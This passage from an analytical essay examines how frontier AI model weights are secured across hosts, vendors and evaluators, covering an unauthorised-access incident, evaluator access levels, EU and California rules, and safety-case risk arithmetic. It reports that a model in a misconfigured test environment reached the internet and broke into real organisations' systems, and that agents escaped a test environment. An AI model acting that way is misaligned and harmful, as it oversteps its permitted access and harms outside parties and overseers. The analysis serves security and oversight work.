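Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. A passage quoted in a Slashdot post of the same title describes the forum as a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models.

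The group needed permission to log in and the model's online address. One person worked for a contractor of Anthropic and already had some access. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* explains that the group guessed the address from the format of Anthropic's addresses for other models. The group knew about that format from data stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traced the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool through which hackers had broken in and allegedly taken about four terabytes of data.

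Mercor and LiteLLM both contributed to the breach, though probably neither would appear on a list of everyone who holds Claude's weights. Guessing the address should not have been enough to get in. It is unclear whether the contractor's account was entitled to use Mythos or had broader permissions than anyone intended.

The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks such as building websites, and never for hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, the group limited itself to such tasks to keep Anthropic from noticing and cutting off its access.

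### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems, and that it uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models. The vendor may therefore not have been one of the Glasswing companies, in which case a shorter list of those companies would not have kept the group out.

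The latest official account seems to be the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin of 28 April, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026). By then Anthropic had reported that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. The bulletin gave the number of unauthorised users as three, based on public reporting. If the dates are right, they had access to the model for two to three weeks.

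Neither the vendor's name nor a full list of the group's prompts seems to be public. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before Bloomberg contacted it. Its statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests that it had not, though it might have said the same thing if it already knew.

The evidence that no weights leaked comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in reassuring its customers. The group's behaviour also supports the claim, because people with their own copy of a model can use it unobserved and don't need to stick to harmless requests to avoid losing access.

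David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the Glasswing companies probably had access. That is a good argument about accounts, and the situation resembles LLaMA's release to many researchers. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and one member of the group already worked for a contractor, an advantage that a foreign intelligence service would first have to acquire.

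### What Anthropic could take back

Anthropic could end the group's access because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The table compares Anthropic's position with that of a developer whose weights have leaked.

| What the developer wants to do | Outsider using an account | Outsider holding a copy |
|---|---|---|
| End the access | Possible; Anthropic reports that it did | Impossible |
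| See what the outsider asks | Possible if somebody keeps logs | Impossible |
| Limit the number of requests or block some of them | Possible | Impossible |
| Keep safety filters running | Possible | Impossible; the holder can leave them out |
| Take back answers the outsider has saved | Impossible | Impossible |

Logs are less useful when someone shares an account or uses it on behalf of others. They may show only that someone used a contractor's account to request a website, which looks like ordinary work. The vendor may also keep some of the logs, which the developer then has to request. Somebody would have to look for other signs of the outsiders, such as one account in use from several places at once.

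The last row of the table matters more for Mythos than for most models. If the group had asked for working attacks on widely used software, it would still have had them after Anthropic closed the account. Software makers could have fixed the flaws those attacks exploited, but only after learning of them.

Saved answers can also help someone imitate a model. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, one account running continuously for two weeks would produce about 60 million tokens. That is far too few to train a model from scratch, since Meta used at least a trillion for each version of LLaMA. But a rival could use them to teach an existing model some of the same skills. Limiting requests would reduce that risk.

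Anthropic's 2025 claim concerned theft of the weights, so this case does not contradict it. The case is more relevant to Anthropic's requirement that nobody access a model deployed on a partner's machines without approval. If that requirement applied to this vendor, either the control failed or the contractor had approval and abused it. If the vendor only had a connection to Mythos running elsewhere, the breach provides little evidence about how well Anthropic's hosts guard the weights.

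### One testing company, several developers

Different developers can also depend on the same supplier. Irregular builds simulated networks in which developers test how well their models can hack. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, it co-wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, describes Irregular as one of the few specialised suppliers of such tests, with about 35 employees.

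In July 2026 Anthropic examined 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude reached the internet while using an Irregular environment and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

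Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that OpenAI and Meta had incidents too, and that Irregular attributed all of them to "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google was the fourth company involved. These incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw to escape from their test environment.

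None of the four developers is reported to have lost weights this way. The case matters because it weakens the assumption that failures are independent. If four developers use four different suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 5% chance of making such a mistake in a given year, the chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 1 in 160,000. If they share one supplier whose mistake affects every client, the chance is 1 in 20.

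A clean record is also weaker evidence when developers share a supplier. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the problem until late July. Before then, each developer could have pointed out that its rivals used Irregular without apparent trouble, although their tests had the same undetected fault.

On the other hand, one client's discovery can help all the others. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the four developers about the breaches before the end of the month. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He presumably meant the day the fault was discovered.

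The public had to wait longer. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the developers disclosed the issue separately, with Google last. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, so somebody assessing another developer's security that month could not have learned from Irregular whether the same fault affected that developer.

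Nothing suggests that Irregular held any of these developers' weights, and Anthropic wrote that the tests ran on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. But if a small company did hold weights from four developers, a single break-in could expose all four models. A developer that lists its suppliers should therefore also check which of them its rivals and other suppliers depend on.

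### Rating the access that evaluators get

Companies like Irregular need some access to a model to test it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined what could go wrong at each level of access. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security research organisation, after three workshops in late 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

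They use three levels, which they took from a 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues.

- At AL1, or black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts, sees the answers and receives basic documentation.
- AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model.
- At AL3, or white-box access, the evaluator can see everything inside the model, including the weights and the intermediate results of its calculations, as well as the training data and detailed records of how the developer built it.

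On this scale, the Discord group had roughly AL1.

Their matrix then rates eight kinds of access against seven security risks and the harmful use that could follow. A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps substantially but is not the main route, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. The four risks below matter most for keeping weights secure.

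| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that continues too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and hidden instructions | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Medium |
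| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Connected tools and outside systems | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could use it to plant a hidden fault or remove safety controls. For theft alone, they rate permission to read the internals higher. They still give access to prompts and answers a medium rating, because an evaluator could use them to train an imitation of the model.

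Some of the gaps are hard to justify. The matrix gives no rating for stolen credentials that lead to connected tools and outside systems, although another table in the same paper lists this as a risk of that access, and the Mythos group got in partly with a contractor's credentials. The matrix also gives no rating for permission to read the internals that is left in place too long, though a forgotten login that can read the weights would be at least as worrying as one for sending prompts.

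The paper also classifies the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure. Meta did not intend to publish the weights, but whoever made the torrent presumably did, so calling the leak an accident leaves out the recipient who broke the rules. A developer that followed this classification might focus on correcting mistakes and put too little effort into choosing and supervising recipients.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples do not involve evaluators. The ratings describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is, so a developer cannot convert "high" into a yearly chance of a leak. The ratings are most useful as a checklist of questions to ask before granting access.

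### Controls on evaluators

Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares responsibility for nearly all the others with the evaluator.

To prevent theft of the model, they suggest that evaluators work with the weights only inside trusted execution environments or other systems that do not let files out. The two parties would log and review each session and screen the evaluator's staff, and the contract would require the evaluator to destroy data afterwards. To guard against stolen credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity and an assessment of the evaluator's security before it gets access. Credentials should expire automatically, and somebody should check for accounts no longer in use.

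Several of these controls would have been relevant to the Mythos case, although they were written for evaluators and the person involved worked for a contractor. A hardware key stops a thief who has only a password, but it does little to stop an employee who deliberately lets friends in. Monitoring was more likely to work, because the group used the model regularly for two weeks. Restricting each account to the models its owner needs would have been even better, unless the contractor needed Mythos for work.

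The Mercor data illustrates another point in the paper, that seemingly low-risk access can lead to something more serious. The format of a web address contains no information about a model's weights, and few companies would guard it closely. But the group also had a working login, and used the format to work out where to look.

### What auditors need to see

If security were the only concern, evaluators would get nothing beyond AL1. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, made the first full argument that AL1 access is too little. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice may be biased. They may also misjudge what caused an answer, since they know little about how the model was designed. Rigorous audits may therefore require access to the model's internals and to information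 about how the developer built it.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in 100,000. An evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior. Someone who can examine the model's internals might find signs of the problem without finding a prompt that triggers it.

Researchers have since tried to specify how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues defined the three levels of access. Hurel and colleagues report that Brundage and colleagues, also writing in 2026, found no agreed meaning of "minimum access". Hurel and colleagues themselves think AL3 probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk. Others have warned that very strict policies could concentrate power in the developers and stifle important research.

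Even full access would not make an audit reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may not reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people had not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Deeper access may therefore help, but its benefit is hard to measure.

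Every evaluator that receives the weights is another holder that could leak them. RAND's SL4 also rules out any third-party access to the weights, so on a strict reading a developer could not give an outside evaluator full white-box access and still claim SL4.

### Looking inside without taking a copy

An evaluator can examine a model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights, so the conflict is less severe than it first appears. There are roughly three ways to arrange this.

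| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | What it adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator receives a copy | Any test, with no need to tell the developer | Another place from which to steal the weights |
| The evaluator works on the developer's machines | Most tests, within the limits the developer sets | More people who may be able to reach the weights |
| The evaluator submits a program and receives only the results | Tests planned in advance | Information that leaks through the results |

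The third arrangement is the easiest to reconcile with SL4, since the evaluator never handles the weights. A developer could run the evaluator's program in a trusted execution environment beside the model and check its output. The developer would have to check carefully, because researchers have recovered part of a commercial language model through ordinary access, in an experiment that Hurel and colleagues cite. This arrangement also makes it slow for an evaluator to follow up an unexpected result, and it lets the developer see, and perhaps refuse, each test.

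Some questions can be answered without access to a model's internals. Anthropic discussed an outside review of the Irregular incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and proposed access to all the transcripts and permission to prompt the models involved. That access suits an investigation of what the models did and why nobody noticed, but it would not be enough to find a hidden fault that had never appeared in a transcript.

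In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. NPR reported that later that month executives of both companies and of Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document presented by President Trump, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An auditor can assess practices through interviews and documents, so that promise alone does not require the companies to give anyone access to the weights.

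Embedding an evaluator is safer than sending out a copy if the evaluator uses the developer's own machines. Anthropic, for instance, could subject the evaluator to the same security keys, second-person approvals and limits on outgoing data as its employees. Embedding also makes the evaluator more dependent on the company. NPR found that outside evaluators already face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. A developer could also cite security as a reason to keep an unwelcome evaluator away from part of a model.

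Giving an embedded evaluator access to read the weights would also reopen the argument about who counts as an insider. Under Holden Karnofsky's last definition, Anthropic's 2025 claim would not cover theft by the evaluator, but under Oliver Habryka's it might have to. A developer could avoid this ambiguity by stating, before evaluators start work, whether its claim covers theft by them.

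## What rules and published safety cases say about copies held by third parties

Anthropic wrote its own security policy, so it could leave "insider" undefined. Governments have also begun to set rules for how developers guard weights. The most relevant are two sets from 2025, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Both are worded broadly enough to cover weights on a host's machines, but neither requires evidence about the host specifically.

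### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Several of these companies also host other developers' models, but the Code covers them as developers of their own models.

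The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training calculations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest LLaMA model, this gives about 5.5 × 10²³, roughly an eighteenth of the threshold. The chapter would therefore probably not have applied to the weights that leaked in 2023.

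The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they mean to resist. The goal must cover insiders, as well as outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. These groups are similar to the crime syndicates RAND describes at SL3. The minimum list doesn't include states, but developers must add any other attackers they expect.

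The chapter then lists security measures, most of which a developer may replace with others that achieve the same objective. None of the measures mentions cloud hosts, so it is unclear how each one applies to them.

| What the developer has to do | What this leaves open at a host |
|---|---|
| Keep a secure registry of all devices and locations that store the weights | Whether the host reports every backup and every copy it moves |
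| Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, with the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that guards keys | Whether the host or the developer controls that chip |
| Use trusted execution environments with attestation "as appropriate" | When they are appropriate, and whether they must resist physical attacks |
| Admit only necessary staff to data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices | Whether the developer may inspect another company's building |
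| Check the background of employees and contractors who could reach the weights | Whether a host's technicians count as contractors |
| Obtain regular outside security reviews if its own expertise is inadequate | Who decides that it is inadequate, and whether the review includes the host |

The registry is the most useful of these for copies held by third parties. Its stated objective is accountability over all copies, so it would have to include those held by hosts and customers. The inspections could help against the physical attacks of 2025, but only if the inspectors opened the servers.

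These measures protect "unreleased" weights. The chapter's glossary does not define the term, but it fairly clearly means weights that have not been published, because developers have to maintain the protection until they publish the weights or securely delete them. Claude's weights therefore remain covered while Anthropic sells access to the model through Amazon or Google.

The chapter defines insider threats as hostile operations by people, or AI systems, "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and adds accidental leaks. The definition depends on access, not employment, so a host's technician could fit it. The examples suggest a narrower reading, as they list senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated their target. But under the European Commission's text, readers should also interpret it according to its purpose of controlling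 serious risks, which favours including the technician. A broad definition of "insider" adds to what the developer must do here, whereas it reduced what Anthropic had promised in its 2025 claim, which excluded sophisticated insiders.

Outsiders will see little of the resulting evidence. A developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that describes its security goal, its measures and how they compare with standards such as RAND's. The developer publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. This is reasonable, because a public list of every building with a copy would help thieves. The AI Office can ask a developer about its hosts, but customers and researchers have to rely on the developer's word.

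If someone steals the weights, the developer has to tell the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. This includes theft from a host, because the definition of theft does not depend on who owns the storage. The chapter does not require the host to alert the developer, so a developer that wants to learn of a theft promptly has to put that duty into its contract with the host.

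Developers must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on hardware they supply or by "on-premise access" (it is unclear whose premises), so they can comply without sending anyone a copy. Evaluators are also subject to the background checks for people who can reach the weights.

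The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This exemption is sensible in most cases, because a thief would usually prefer the better model, which is free. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the text does not explain how to compare the two models.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses ten topics, including how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

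The phrase "internal or external parties" avoids the question of who counts as an insider. Anthropic's framework would have to address the threat of a Microsoft engineer copying Claude's weights without permission, whether the engineer was considered internal or external.

The word "unreleased" is harder to interpret because the law does not define it. It could mean that the public cannot download the weights, in which case the requirement covers a model that customers already use through a partner's cloud, or that the model is not yet on sale, in which case the requirement ends at launch. The law gives some support to the second, narrower meaning because it requires developers to publish each model's "release date" when they deploy it, even if the model is available only through an API.

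The broader meaning still makes more sense. The requirement is about weights, and selling a model's answers does not release its weights to anybody. The narrower meaning would also remove the protection just as the developer sends copies to more data centres. It is less clear whether weights sent to a few customers, as Miqu's were, have been released to them. Copies for evaluators are easier to classify, because the law does not treat access for testing as deployment.

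Even when read broadly, SB 53 does not set a level of security, so it is better suited to exposing broken commitments than to ensuring that those commitments are adequate. A developer must describe its approach, but could apparently comply by describing weak protections at its hosts and then applying them. It may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, though it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

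The law forbids false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. This ban could apply to a developer that claimed its weights were secure everywhere while knowing that a host could take them. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely used the broad definition of "insider" would probably be exempt. An amendment to the bill cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

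California's reporting rule is also narrow. A developer has to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers had limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A developer that discovered the theft of its model from a host could therefore often stay silent in California but would have to report it to the EU within five days. California's reports would omit most thefts that had not yet led to harm.

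### Two attempts to regulate the host

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a rule that placed conditions on the host itself. The rule added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this control would have been the first export control on model weights in US law.

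The rule let approved companies, called validated end users, obtain advanced chips for data centres abroad. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security required them to store or transfer the controlled weights only at sites in listed countries. Its conditions did not prohibit API access, so a customer elsewhere could have used a model whose weights had to stay in a listed country.

The company's data centres also had to meet the FedRAMP High baseline, a demanding set of US government security requirements. According to Coalfire, a security consultancy, an outside assessor would have had to confirm compliance every year. Neither the EU's Code nor SB 53 requires a yearly outside check of each host. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the security requirements as rules for storing advanced chips. Such an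 assessment could have shown that a building was well guarded without showing whether the host's administrators could read the weights.

The government withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The bureau planned a replacement and told its staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime.

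The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, like the EU's. It says that a developer working with an outside provider must carry out a due diligence assessment and should ensure that the provider follows the code too. The EU's list of security measures has no such clause. The developer still decides how thorough the assessment should be, and a questionnaire that the host fills in might be enough.

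### When the developer owns the cloud

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks that call for stronger protection of more capable models. The same promise to protect "our weights" would need different support at each company, because Google owns a cloud and OpenAI has relied more on other companies' machines.

An argument that OpenAI's model weights are secure would need a premise about each machine owner, including the public cloud provider that ran some of its research systems and the American government, which owns the Venado supercomputer. A promise that named only OpenAI's employees and networks would leave out both. Readers can check any framework for a clause on partners' machines like the one in Anthropic's 2025 standard.

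For copies of Gemini in its own data centres, Google does not need to assume that a separate company will not steal from it. A Google executive who had Gemini copied might break internal rules but would not be taking a rival's model, so the scenario that worried Habryka does not arise.

Google still has to keep out hackers, stop its cloud customers from reaching one another's data, and trust the suppliers of its hardware and software. It also has to trust the technicians who can open its servers, and those it employs are insiders under any definition. If Google excluded insiders with access to systems that process weights, as Anthropic did, the exclusion could cover thousands of people even under an ordinary reading of "insider". The security of Gemini copies on customers' own servers also depends on those customers, whoever owns the cloud.

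Common ownership also removes a check. A developer that rents machines from a rival has a reason to demand logs, audits and the right to inspect, and the contract records what it obtained. Inside one company, the cloud division and the AI laboratory report to the same executives, who may prefer to settle such questions quietly, so Google's claim would need evidence from someone outside both divisions.

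### Safety cases that depend on secure weights

Some published safety cases concern misuse, where people use a model to cause serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to help much. In a control safety case, the model is capable enough, but the developer argues that its safeguards prevent misuse.

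Theft of the weights does more damage to a control case than to a case based on the model's lack of capability, because a thief who has a capable model can remove the safeguards on which the control case depends. An incapable model could not help a thief much, although further training might change that.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and colleagues, sketches a control case for concluding that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set threshold. Tests of the safeguards can support that conclusion for people who reach the model through the developer's service, but not for someone with a copy, who does not have to get past the safeguards.

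A developer that wants to extend the conclusion to everyone therefore also needs the premise that nobody likely to misuse the model has the weights. It can argue for this premise separately or assume it. If it cites its own security claim, the safety case has every gap that claim has, including any failure to cover a host or customer.

The example case also allows the developer time to notice a growing risk and change its deployment before the risk crosses the threshold, with one month as an arbitrary placeholder. That time does not help after a leak, because changing the deployment does not affect a stolen copy.

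The effect on the conclusion is easy to calculate. Let s be the yearly risk of the harm while the safeguards work, u the risk once somebody has an unprotected copy, and t the chance of such a leak. The total risk is then

(1 − t) × s + t × u.

Suppose s is 0.1%, u is 5% and the developer's threshold is 0.2%. If t is zero, the risk is half of what the threshold allows, so the case succeeds. The next table uses the invented leak probabilities from the earlier example of a developer with hosts and customers.

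| Who holds copies | Chance of a leak in a year | Total risk of the harm | Below the 0.2% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 1% | 0.15% | Yes |
| Developer and three hosts | 3.9% | 0.29% | No |
| Developer, three hosts, 20 customers | 36% | 1.9% | No |

The case fails once the chance of a leak exceeds about 2%, and even perfect safeguards would raise that limit only to 4%. The calculation is too simple because it treats every leak as equally dangerous. A rival that kept the weights to itself would add less to this risk than a public torrent would, so a developer could reasonably use a different u for each kind of thief.

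### Rewriting one claim

Take the claim "our weights are protected against criminal groups". Suppose that the developer who makes it keeps the model in its own data centre and runs it at two cloud companies, Host A and Host B. A backup company stores an encrypted copy, and a bank runs a compressed copy in its own building. A testing company works on the developer's machines and has no copy. The claim might then read:

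> There is at most a 5% chance that a criminal group will obtain a usable copy of this model, compressed or not, during 2027 from any of the five places that hold one: our data centre, Host A, Host B, the backup company and the bank. We define a criminal group as up to ten skilled people with several months and €1 million. They may steal passwords, bribe staff or attack a supplier. We make no claim about states, or about a host or customer whose managers decide to take the weights.

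The mention of bribery matters because the EU's definition of outside groups assumes they have no existing access. Without that mention, a gang that pays one of the bank's technicians would count as neither an outsider nor an insider.

The developer next divides the 5% among the holders and attaches evidence to each.

| Holder | Share of the 5% | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | 1% | Results of break-in attempts by hired testers in the past year; records of everyone who opened the files |
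| Host A, which runs the model in trusted execution environments | 0.5% | Attestation records for processors and accelerators; proof that the developer controls the key and that the host has installed security updates |
| Host B, which uses ordinary machines and holds the key | 1.5% | An audit of the machines that run this model; a break-in test; how the host stores and replaces its signing keys; access logs sent to the developer |
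| Backup company | 0.5% | Proof that the file is encrypted and that the company has never held the key |
| Bank | 1.5% | A list of staff who can copy the file; a test of the bank's network and server room; a duty to report breaches and delete the copy |

The shares add up to 5%, so the total risk cannot exceed that figure even if the holders' failures are related. The shares are limits the developer sets itself, and no audit can measure a risk as small as 0.5%. They are useful because they show where the developer is relying on judgement. A reader who thinks 1.5% is too optimistic for the bank can dispute the figure and work out the effect on the total.

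The developer also has to show that the list is complete. It could compare its registry with the records of every key it has issued, its bills from cloud companies and any large transfers out of its network. It should confirm that the testing company could not have saved a copy, and ask both hosts whether they keep backups of their own.

If the bank refuses to let anybody test its systems, the developer has no good evidence for that share. The developer could take back the copy and offer the bank API access, or install locked hardware that the developer controls. It could also exclude the bank from the claim, which would then be accurate but of little use in a safety case about misuse.
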